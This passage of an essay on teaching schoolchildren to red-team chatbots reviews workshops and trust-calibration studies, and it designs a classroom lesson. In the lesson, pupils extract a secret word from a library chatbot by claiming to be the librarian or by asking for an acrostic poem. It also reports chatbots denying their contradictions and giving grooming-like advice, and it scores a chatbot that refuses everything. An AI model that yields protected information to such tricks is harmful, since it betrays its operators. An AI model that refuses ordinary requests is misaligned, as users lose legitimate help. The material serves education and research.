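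After an introduction to threat models and some techniques, the participants role-played with live chatbots in two scenarios, a "virtual therapist" and a teaching assistant called "Ask the Historian". They then practised turning their findings into recommendations for product teams, lawyers and company leaders.

One participant told the historian chatbot that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and it kept repeating this invented fact in later replies. In the therapy scenario, a participant playing a depressed person asked for the tallest buildings in New York and got a list of landmarks. After another conversation switched from English to Spanish, the model gave unrequested advice on infidelity. When participants confronted it about its inconsistent recommendations, it denied contradicting itself. Weedon and colleagues say that the models did refuse openly harmful requests. They give no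 success rates, so their examples show that such failures can happen but not how often a student would encounter one.

Other exercises involve only discussion. The Government of Canada's *Scenario* gives groups of 4 to 15 people the story of a naval cadet who spends nearly twenty minutes producing a report with ChatGPT, does not check it and cites no sources, and whose instructor suspects that something is wrong. *Cheat the System* (Kayser, 2026), a session for educators by the nonprofit aiEDU, includes a tabletop exercise on academic integrity called "You Make the Call". Such discussions cost almost nothing and don't expose participants to a chatbot's worst replies. They suit questions about what people should do, but a group can't discover an unknown weakness in a model just by talking.

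### Marking an attack

A mark should not depend mainly on whether the attack worked, because success is partly down to luck and the model. The criteria in MediaSmarts' *Assessment Rubric*, for an activity in which students design a chatbot, include choosing suitable guardrails and applying what they learned from red teaming to a different chatbot. These are sensible things to assess, but the rubric's four levels differ mostly in phrases such as "some effectiveness" and "considerable effectiveness", so two teachers could easily give the same work different marks.

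Yocam and colleagues define their levels by what a learner can do without help. In the technical part of their framework, a novice recognises that a small change to the input can break a model. An apprentice can carry out an attack and apply a defence. A practitioner can test a defence with attacks that adapt to it, and report how well it held up, along with the attack and evaluation used. A teacher can check most of this from a student's log. The framework also has versions for teachers and administrators, who at the highest level should ask what attack a vendor used to test its claim that its product is robust. Yocam and colleagues have not yet validated the levels with learners.

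### Should schoolchildren learn to red-team?

Walton and Bae (2025), in *The Right to Red-Team*, a position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, argue that they should. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Language models and agents are becoming part of more and more areas of society.
2. Citizens therefore need to be able to probe these systems critically, understand their limits, recognise manipulation and hold the systems to account.
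3. Passive AI literacy does not give people these abilities. They need skills in responsible adversarial prompting and ethical "hacking".
4. A generation with such skills is vital for keeping AI transparent, preventing undue influence and making public engagement with it democratic.
5. Education from kindergarten to the end of secondary school should therefore teach these skills actively.

Few people would dispute that AI is spreading or that citizens should be able to question it, but the claim that they need adversarial skills to do so is controversial. A pupil can learn that a fluent answer may be false by checking it in a book. An attack is a better way to teach that a chatbot's rules are not fixed, and that a change of wording can make it do something it refused a minute earlier. That seems worth knowing for anyone who will rely on such a system, but one good exercise may be enough to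 teach it.

Teaching pupils to find flaws is also not enough to hold developers accountable. A pupil who finds a serious flaw still needs somebody to report it to, and developers exclude most jailbreaks from their public reward programmes. Teenagers in the workshops run by Solyst and colleagues mostly suggested sending reports to the people who build AI, but one expected companies to ignore the reports because "they just want money".

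The most obvious objection is that such lessons give students practice in misuse. Heverin's students tried to get malicious code, and some of their attempts worked. Heverin replies that their sense of responsibility grew with their skill. One student worried about what somebody with bad intentions could do, and another told him, "I am very ethical, so everything is okay." But the students knew that their teacher would read or hear these remarks, and the study did not follow the students after the project. Yocam and colleagues accept that every technique in their framework could also do harm, and conclude that a course must teach when not to use each one, and why.

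It is better to give students a harmless goal. Getting a chatbot to reveal a flower's name teaches much the same lesson as getting it to write a keylogger, without leaving the student with malware. Students could still use the techniques for worse goals, but the techniques are already public, and a determined student can find them without a teacher. The lesson probably makes more difference to students who would never have thought of trying, so it needs clear rules about which systems the class may attack.

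Exposure to harmful content is harder to rule out. Weedon and colleagues report that some chatbots in their workshop gave advice that could pass for guidance on grooming children. The adults who saw it were attending a conference on online safety, but a class of 12-year-olds should not have to read it. Solyst and colleagues told their teenage participants not to enter personal information or anything unsuitable for school, but one participant began typing an ordinary question into the search bar and got a suggestion about a quarrelling married couple, which made her uncomfortable. Restricting what students type therefore does not prevent all inappropriate output, although such content made up only 2.8 per cent of the problems that the teenagers identified.

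A closed practice system with a harmless secret, such as the name of a flower, removes most of this risk. However, it does not show pupils how a companion chatbot might respond to someone who is lonely, which is one of the reasons for the lesson. A teacher could cover this with a written conversation that she has read beforehand, and have pupils attempt attacks only on the practice system.

Attacks on a commercial chatbot may also breach its terms of service, and pupils could lose their accounts. Age limits apply as well. Solyst and colleagues recruited no one under 13, the youngest age at which participants could use the tools. HackerOne's safe harbour applies only to companies that adopt it, so a school cannot assume that it covers a homework assignment. Local models and games that invite attacks avoid most of these problems, but the games still collect data. Lakera has published attacks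 from Gandalf, and Hacc-Man asks players for their age and gender and for consent to release their data anonymously. Pupils should keep personal details out of their messages there too.

Red-teaming exercises also place a burden on teachers. Heverin had 12 students and had taught his elective for three years, whereas a history teacher may have thirty pupils and little time to prepare. Yocam and colleagues analysed a national survey of American public school teachers and found that only 34.5 per cent reported a school policy on AI. Of these, 36.2 per cent called the policy very or extremely clear, so only about one teacher in eight has a clear policy to rely on. Most teachers expected their own use of AI to make teaching easier, but 61.9 per cent expected students' use to make it harder.

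Ready-made games reduce preparation, and a table discussion needs no computers. Training may also help, though not always as its organisers expect. In *Pedagogical Unforgetting Through Red-Teaming*, an April 2026 conference study, 25 educators carried out red-teaming exercises and wrote reflections. Some developed safety rules, others redesigned their courses to expose the limits of AI, and a third group decided to keep parts of their teaching free of AI. That third choice is a reasonable response to seeing a chatbot fail, and schools that train teachers in red teaming should be prepared for it.

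These objections are strong reasons not to give children unrestricted use of commercial chatbots, but they are much weaker reasons to avoid a short exercise on a system the school controls.

### A lesson with the library's chatbot

The library's chatbot is a suitable target for pupils aged about 12 and over, and two class periods should be enough. The teacher installs a small open-weight model on a school computer, disconnects the computer from the internet, and gives the model the library's system prompt, with "marigold" as the harmless secret. The system contains no borrowers' records and has no tools.

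The teacher then tries some attacks herself. If the chatbot gives the secret word to anyone who asks, or never gives it at all, she changes the system prompt until some attempts work and others fail. She also checks whether the model produces anything unsuitable. At the start of the lesson, she tells the class that they have permission to attack this system and no other.

The pupils work in groups of three or four. Before sending anything, each group writes down three messages and predicts in how many of five new conversations each one will get the model to reveal the word. They predict first because any result is easy to explain afterwards. Every group gets the same number of attempts, so a group cannot win just by being more patient.

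A leak counts only if the group can write down the correct word and point to the part of the reply that gave it away. One group's log might look like this, with invented results:

| Message | Predicted leaks | Actual leaks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the word directly | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Five refusals |
| Claims to come from the librarian | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | The word appears in the reply |
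| Asks for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of the word | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | The first letters spell the word |

If the group had recorded only its successes, it would have remembered the poem and forgotten that its most confident prediction was wrong.

Next, the group explains one result and devises a test that could disprove the explanation. The pupils might think that the poem works because the chatbot never has to write the word out. They can test this by asking for an ordinary poem about flowers. If that reveals the word just as often, the first letters are not the reason. The group also needs to check failed attacks, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spell "library", which isn't secret. If the model can't write that either, its failure to leak "marigold" in a poem is not evidence that its safeguards work.

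In the second period, each group chooses a repair. It can rewrite the system prompt, add a filter, or remove the word from the chatbot and check children's guesses with a separate form. If the teacher cannot program a filter, a pupil can act as one by reading each reply before the attackers see it and withholding any that breaks the group's written rule. The class now knows the old word, so the teacher changes it to "lavender", and the groups swap systems for the retest.

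The new attackers hold ten conversations in which they try old attacks, variations on them and ideas of their own. The teacher also runs ten ordinary conversations with questions such as when the library closes or where to find a book of poems. Pfister and colleagues propose a score that combines the two results:

V = (1 − λ) · Q + λ · R

Q is the share of attackers who fail, and R is the share of ordinary users who are never blocked. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the ordinary users count. The class can count each conversation as one attacker or one ordinary user. The next table shows invented results for four repairs, including one that makes the model refuse everything.

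| Repair | Attacks that fail | Ordinary conversations that work | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter system prompt | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Filter that blocks every poem | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Chatbot that refuses everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Word moved to a separate form | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

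With λ at 0.2, a chatbot that refuses everything scores better than the poem filter, although no library would want it. The pupils can debate which value of λ is right, and will probably notice that no calculation can settle it. Ten conversations are also very few, since a repair that survives ten independent attacks could still fail about a quarter of the time. Moving the word to a form avoids this uncertainty because the chatbot cannot reveal a word it does not have.

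The teacher marks the predictions, the log, the explanation and the retest, but not the number of leaks. A group that never got the word can still earn full marks if it recorded its attempts properly and tested its explanation.

The lesson closes with a discussion of disclosure. The pupils imagine that they have accidentally found the poem trick on the real library's chatbot, and decide whom to tell first, what to report and how long to wait before telling anyone else. Waiting three months would be pointless, because the treasure hunt ends with the summer. The library can fix the problem itself, so there is little reason to tell the model's developer first. The decision is harder for a pupil whose younger brother is taking part in the hunt and has just asked for a hint.

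## What learners gain from seeing AI fail

A pupil who has attacked the library's chatbot in class may gain four things. She may feel more confident about testing chatbots. She may know enough to explain how the poem revealed the word. She may be better at finding failures in a chatbot she has never used. And she may make better decisions in ordinary use, for example by checking the closing time on the library's own page before arranging to meet a friend there.

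Few pupils will test chatbots for a living, so for most of them the main benefit is making better decisions about when to trust AI output. They can err through over-reliance, which means accepting output that is wrong, or under-reliance, which means rejecting output that is right. A lesson that reduces one can increase the other, so researchers need to measure both.

### Confidence and test scores

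Most classroom reports measure only confidence or knowledge. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of AI training for educators rest almost entirely on self-reports and knowledge tests. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) adds that studies in schools are often small or lack a comparison group, as with Heverin's class of 12.

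Other small studies have similar limits. In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), 18 students' average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 204 to 229 points over a course. In *Cracking Aegis* (2025), 22 people played an attacker seeking private information and afterwards reported being more careful with their own data. Participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) said that vague risks they had heard about in the media had become concrete, and one wanted red teaming to be a compulsory school subject. But many had joined to learn about the dangers of AI, so they were likely to value the experience. *I Like That You Have to Poke Around* (2025) describes an exercise in which learners try to get patient data out of a simulated medical chatbot, but the favourable opinions in it come from instructors.

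A comparison group can change the conclusion about whether an exercise works. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), people who used an interactive simulation about language models rated their AI literacy at 3.56 beforehand and 3.77 afterwards. People who got static material also improved, and the two groups hardly differed after adjusting for initial ratings (p = 0.98). Some exercises do better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a randomised study, 141 adults who role-played a model's training rated themselves at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 adults in a control group.

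Even a real rise in confidence may not mean a rise in ability. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that self-reported AI literacy differs from scores on objective tests. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and their confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right.

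The results of knowledge tests can also depend on which test is used. The trainees in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) did significantly better on quizzes after each unit of their course, but their scores on two broader tests of AI literacy did not significantly improve. The quizzes probably measured what the units had just taught.

### Reading about ChatGPT's limits

Puppart and Aru (2025) measured students' decisions directly in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

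Each student then got eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong, but the students did not know this. For each puzzle, they first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if they declined, chose from four other options.

| | Introduction only | Text about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |

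Across both groups, students accepted 52.1 per cent of the wrong answers. The text about limits did not significantly reduce this share, but it made students significantly more likely to reject right answers. Students who had read it also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so a survey alone would have made the text look successful.

The combined effect depends on how often the advice is right. If a is the share of advice that is right, u the rate of under-reliance and o the rate of over-reliance, then:

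share of good decisions = a · (1 − u) + (1 − a) · (1 − o)

In the experiment, ChatGPT was right half the time (a = 0.5), and the text lowered the share of good decisions from 62.5 to 57.2 per cent. If ChatGPT had been right nine times in ten and the students had behaved the same way, the share would have fallen from 77 to 62 per cent. With the same behaviour, the text would help only if ChatGPT were right less than 29 per cent of the time. The formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, but accepting a wrong dose of medicine is usually worse than looking up a right one unnecessarily.

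Spotting a wrong answer did not help the students much in finding the right one, so a pupil who distrusts a chatbot still needs another way to find the answer. The students rejected 69 wrong answers but then chose the correct option only 22 times. This is 32 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect on over-reliance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, though mostly with simulated AI systems rather than ChatGPT. General aversion to ChatGPT remains a plausible explanation for their result. They doubt it because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too, but over-reliance did fall slightly.

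The students' mistakes suggest that a better lesson could teach pupils to look for inconsistencies in an AI's explanations. In one puzzle, ChatGPT's working included an object that weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. However, many wrong answers contain none.

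### A workshop with practice

Clerc and colleagues gave pupils more time and had them practise. Their two-hour workshop at a French middle school covered how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Each small group then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not, all aged about 13 to 15, solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained all the necessary details and three left some out, just as asking the library's chatbot "Is it open?" leaves out the day. The pupils did not know that some prompts were incomplete.

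| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Complete prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop pupils rejected more of the incomplete prompts but not significantly more of the complete ones, which is the opposite of the pattern in the Estonian experiment. Overall, though, they were not significantly better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart (p = 0.15). They were better at judging when the chatbot's answer was right. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem.

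The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the practice accounts for their different results. The workshop lasted about thirty times as long as the reading, the pupils were younger, and they could ask the chatbot further questions, whereas the Estonian students saw only a screenshot.

The French study also assigned classes to the workshop by timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed in science ability or in their teachers. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less motivated than the rest, their absence made the workshop look better. The follow-up rates cover only pupils who had accepted an incomplete prompt, and the workshop changed which pupils did so.

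To protect privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they could not assess how good the follow-up questions were. Neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against outside sources, which pupils need to do when a chatbot gives a clear, complete but false answer.

The pupils' opinions of their own abilities, collected in a questionnaire about AI, had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01). A teacher who relied on the questionnaire would have missed most of what the workshop changed.

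### Chatbots that educators built

Xiao and colleagues studied how well people find AI failures outside the classroom. Eighty-seven educators in higher education took an online course on AI's abilities and limits, in which they wrote prompts and evaluated answers. They then built 214 chatbots for their own work, such as tutors and assistants that explain course rules. Thirty-six of these reached real users. The researchers compared the educators' test conversations with 902 later conversations over a year and a half.

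The researchers sorted users' messages by purpose and checked whether each chatbot's builder had already tried that kind of use. Builders had tried 91 per cent of the ordinary uses, but only 6 of the 23 adversarial ones (26 per cent). The adversarial uses included asking for exercise answers, having the chatbot write an assignment, and attempting a jailbreak. The library's staff would make the same mistake if they tested their chatbot with questions about loans and opening hours but never asked it for the secret word.

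In 38 per cent of the failures that users encountered, the chatbot gave an answer it should have withheld, compared with 4 per cent of the failures in the builders' tests. Almost all of these answers (92 per cent) came from chatbots whose instructions already forbade direct answers. The builders knew about the risk, but most had not tried to break their own rule against it.

Chatbots that were tested more did not have fewer failures. The correlation between testing and failures was 0.05, although with only 36 chatbots the true value could be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. Testing may have failed to help because it covered the wrong uses, as Xiao and colleagues suspect. Or builders may have spent more time on chatbots that already had problems. The platform did not keep earlier versions of the instructions, so the researchers could not see whether a failed test had led builders to fix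 them.

The educators were not tested before the course and there was no comparison group, so the study cannot show whether they improved. The study is better evidence of what they still did not do after training. Xiao and colleagues recommend collecting the adversarial uses that past users tried and having each new builder test at least one conversation of every kind. This is a sensible use of the data, but nobody has yet tested whether it reduces failures.

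### The missing comparison

None of the three studies compares a red-teaming exercise with another lesson. The Estonian students read a text, the French pupils practised judging prompts and answers, and the educators built chatbots. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned learners either to attack a chatbot or to spend the same time on something else, and then measured their decisions. Walton and Bae argue for red teaming in schools but do not test it.

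In the closest study, *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 people in the United States tested whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair responses. The task is much like a red-teaming exercise, but perceived trustworthiness is an attitude, so someone can trust chatbots less after such an exercise and still accept the next wrong answer.

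Evidence on how long any benefit lasts is just as scarce. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, and Puppart and Aru tested theirs immediately. The conversations in the study of educators cover a much longer period, but they record how people used the chatbots, not what the builders remembered. Lessons on resisting misinformation often lose their effect over time, and lessons about AI may too.

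### Caution or blanket distrust

A dramatic failure is memorable, but it can teach learners to distrust an AI system too much. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, describe calibrated trust as confidence that matches what a system can do. A pupil who sees a library's chatbot invent a closing time should check such facts in future. If she concludes that everything it says is false, she will also ignore its correct directions to the poetry shelves.

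Haritz and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more likely to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a single mistake. They were less likely to reject it if they could adjust its output, even slightly. Haritz and colleagues therefore want learners to modify systems and explain errors as well as observe them. Having pupils repair the library's chatbot after attacking it might likewise keep them from distrusting AI altogether. But the experiments concerned people who used an algorithm's predictions, and Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that their teaching framework is untested.

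People also react very differently to failures. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said that false answers had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a small loss and 31 per cent a large one. Some adapted reasonably by trusting a model only for unimportant questions. The same lesson could therefore make one pupil more careful, put another off chatbots altogether and have no effect on a third.

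In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 500 people, information about risks reduced trust in language models as a source of health information but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. Those who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, with no gain in confidence.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether exposing a model's limitations helps ordinary users judge it. They recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom and showed them predictions from a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions. It was not a language model, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. Each person received one of five introductions:

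- no example predictions;
- examples in which the program was confident;
- examples in which it was unconfident;
- one example of each kind;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

The participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated the predictions' accuracy. Confident and unconfident examples had practically the same effect. Only demonstrating limitations made a reliable difference compared with showing no examples. This difference appeared in the ratings of individual predictions but not in a general questionnaire about trust, and even in those ratings it was inconsistent across measures. The participants' judgement did not improve as they saw more cases.

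Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The set of cases accounted for 30.6 per cent of the variation in how far trust differed from the program's actual performance, and the introduction added 3.2 per cent. However, this measure depends on the program's accuracy as well as on people's trust. If everyone rated their trust at 70 per cent, people who saw the program get 90 per cent of cases right would be off by 20 points, and those who saw it get 75 per cent right would be off by 5, even if nobody had noticed the difference in accuracy. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation and the introduction for a further 5.4 per cent.

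The participants also did not find out which predictions were correct, so they had little chance to learn from experience. In a red-teaming exercise, by contrast, the pupils know the secret word and can see at once whether the chatbot has revealed it. A lesson about ordinary errors needs the same kind of feedback.

Even experts find it hard to accept good advice and resist bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's help. They adopted the model's right answer 64.3 per cent of the time when their own was wrong, and resisted its wrong answer 64.6 per cent of the time when their own was right. When the model's answer came with a source that seemed to support it, adoption of right answers rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but resistance to wrong ones fell from 92 to 35 per cent. Pupils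 who learn only to look for a citation might therefore become easier to mislead.

### When the practice chatbot is too weak

Teachers have good reason to use a weak model. *Credibility Calibration in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) argues that it gives students regular chances to examine and correct its answers, whereas a commercial system's fluent, confident replies can make them too certain. But an attack that works on a small model may fail on a frontier model, as results from the agent competitions showed, so students could greatly overestimate how easy frontier models are to break.

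A pupil could also make the opposite mistake. After breaking the practice chatbot in five minutes, she might try the same poem on a commercial one, get a refusal and conclude that the commercial chatbot's ordinary answers are reliable too.

A weak model's errors are easier to see than a strong model's. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) suggests that students catch obvious errors in subjects they know but miss subtle ones in unfamiliar or complex subjects, where they most need help. It cites research in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with only 55 per cent accuracy. Practice at spotting obvious errors, such as a misspelling of France's capital, may therefore do little to prepare pupils for plausible ones, such as a false account of the French tax system.

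Some practice systems create their own failures. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils wrote instructions for a chatbot, and a separate model graded them for clarity, specific limits and coherence. If any grade was low, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to make them false but still fluent. This ensured that pupils met convincing errors. But because poor instructions triggered the false answers, pupils might conclude that good instructions guarantee true ones, which they don't with a real model.

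Selecting real errors causes a milder version of this problem. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), a researcher showed pupils questions that ChatGPT-5 was already known to answer incorrectly. The pupils tried the same questions themselves, then looked for errors on topics of their own. The prepared questions reliably produce an error to discuss, but pupils can't learn from them how often the model is wrong. A teacher could add twenty ordinary questions, chosen without regard to whether the model gets them wrong, and have the class count the mistakes.

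### A trial that could settle the question

A useful trial would randomly assign whole classes, because pupils who attack a chatbot will tell their classmates about it. Four groups would help distinguish the main explanations for any benefit. The first would attack and repair a practice chatbot, as in the library lesson. The second would watch a teacher demonstrate the same failures. The third would spend the same time checking a chatbot's answers against other sources. The fourth would have its usual lessons and could do the exercise after the trial. If pupils who attacked the chatbot did no better than those who watched, the benefit would come from seeing failures rather than causing them.

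The researchers would measure all four outcomes before the lesson, a week after it and again after three months, with new questions each time:

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Pupils rate how well they could test a chatbot and judge its answers |
| Knowledge | Pupils explain why an unfamiliar failure happened |
| Skill at finding failures | Pupils look for weaknesses in a new chatbot with a fixed number of attempts, and predict which questions a model will get wrong |
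| Decisions in ordinary use | Pupils answer a question, see a current model's answer and decide whether to change their own |

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) propose the prediction task, which measures whether people can use a model's patterns of failure to anticipate its errors. Earlier attempts to reduce over-reliance by teaching people these patterns had not fully succeeded. A pupil who can anticipate errors but still accepts wrong answers has a different problem from one who never learned the patterns.

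The decision test should include both right and wrong answers, and researchers should score the two separately. Some of the errors should be subtle and in subjects the pupils do not know well. All the answers should come from a current model that pupils use, not from the practice chatbot. As in the Estonian experiment, the researchers should not reveal beforehand that they are studying reliance on AI, because pupils who know they are looking for errors will be more suspicious than usual. The researchers should also follow up absent pupils, so that the results don't depend on who turned up.

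Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points in over-reliance between two groups, and pupils' rates have a standard deviation of 25 points. With individual random assignment, they would need about 153 pupils in each group:

n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (25/8)² ≈ 153

Pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other, so each additional classmate adds less information. If 10 per cent of the variation lies between classes of 25, the number of pupils needed rises by a factor of 1 + 24 · 0.1 = 3.4, to about 520 pupils or 21 classes per group. Four groups would need 84 classes and about 2,100 pupils, which several school districts could manage together but a single teacher could not.

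The case for red teaming would be strongest if, after three months, the attackers accepted fewer wrong answers than the other groups but just as many right ones. If they rejected more of both, the exercise would have taught them distrust. If they were better at breaking new chatbots but judged answers no differently from the other groups, the exercise would still be good training for future testers, though schools would have little reason to give it to every pupil.
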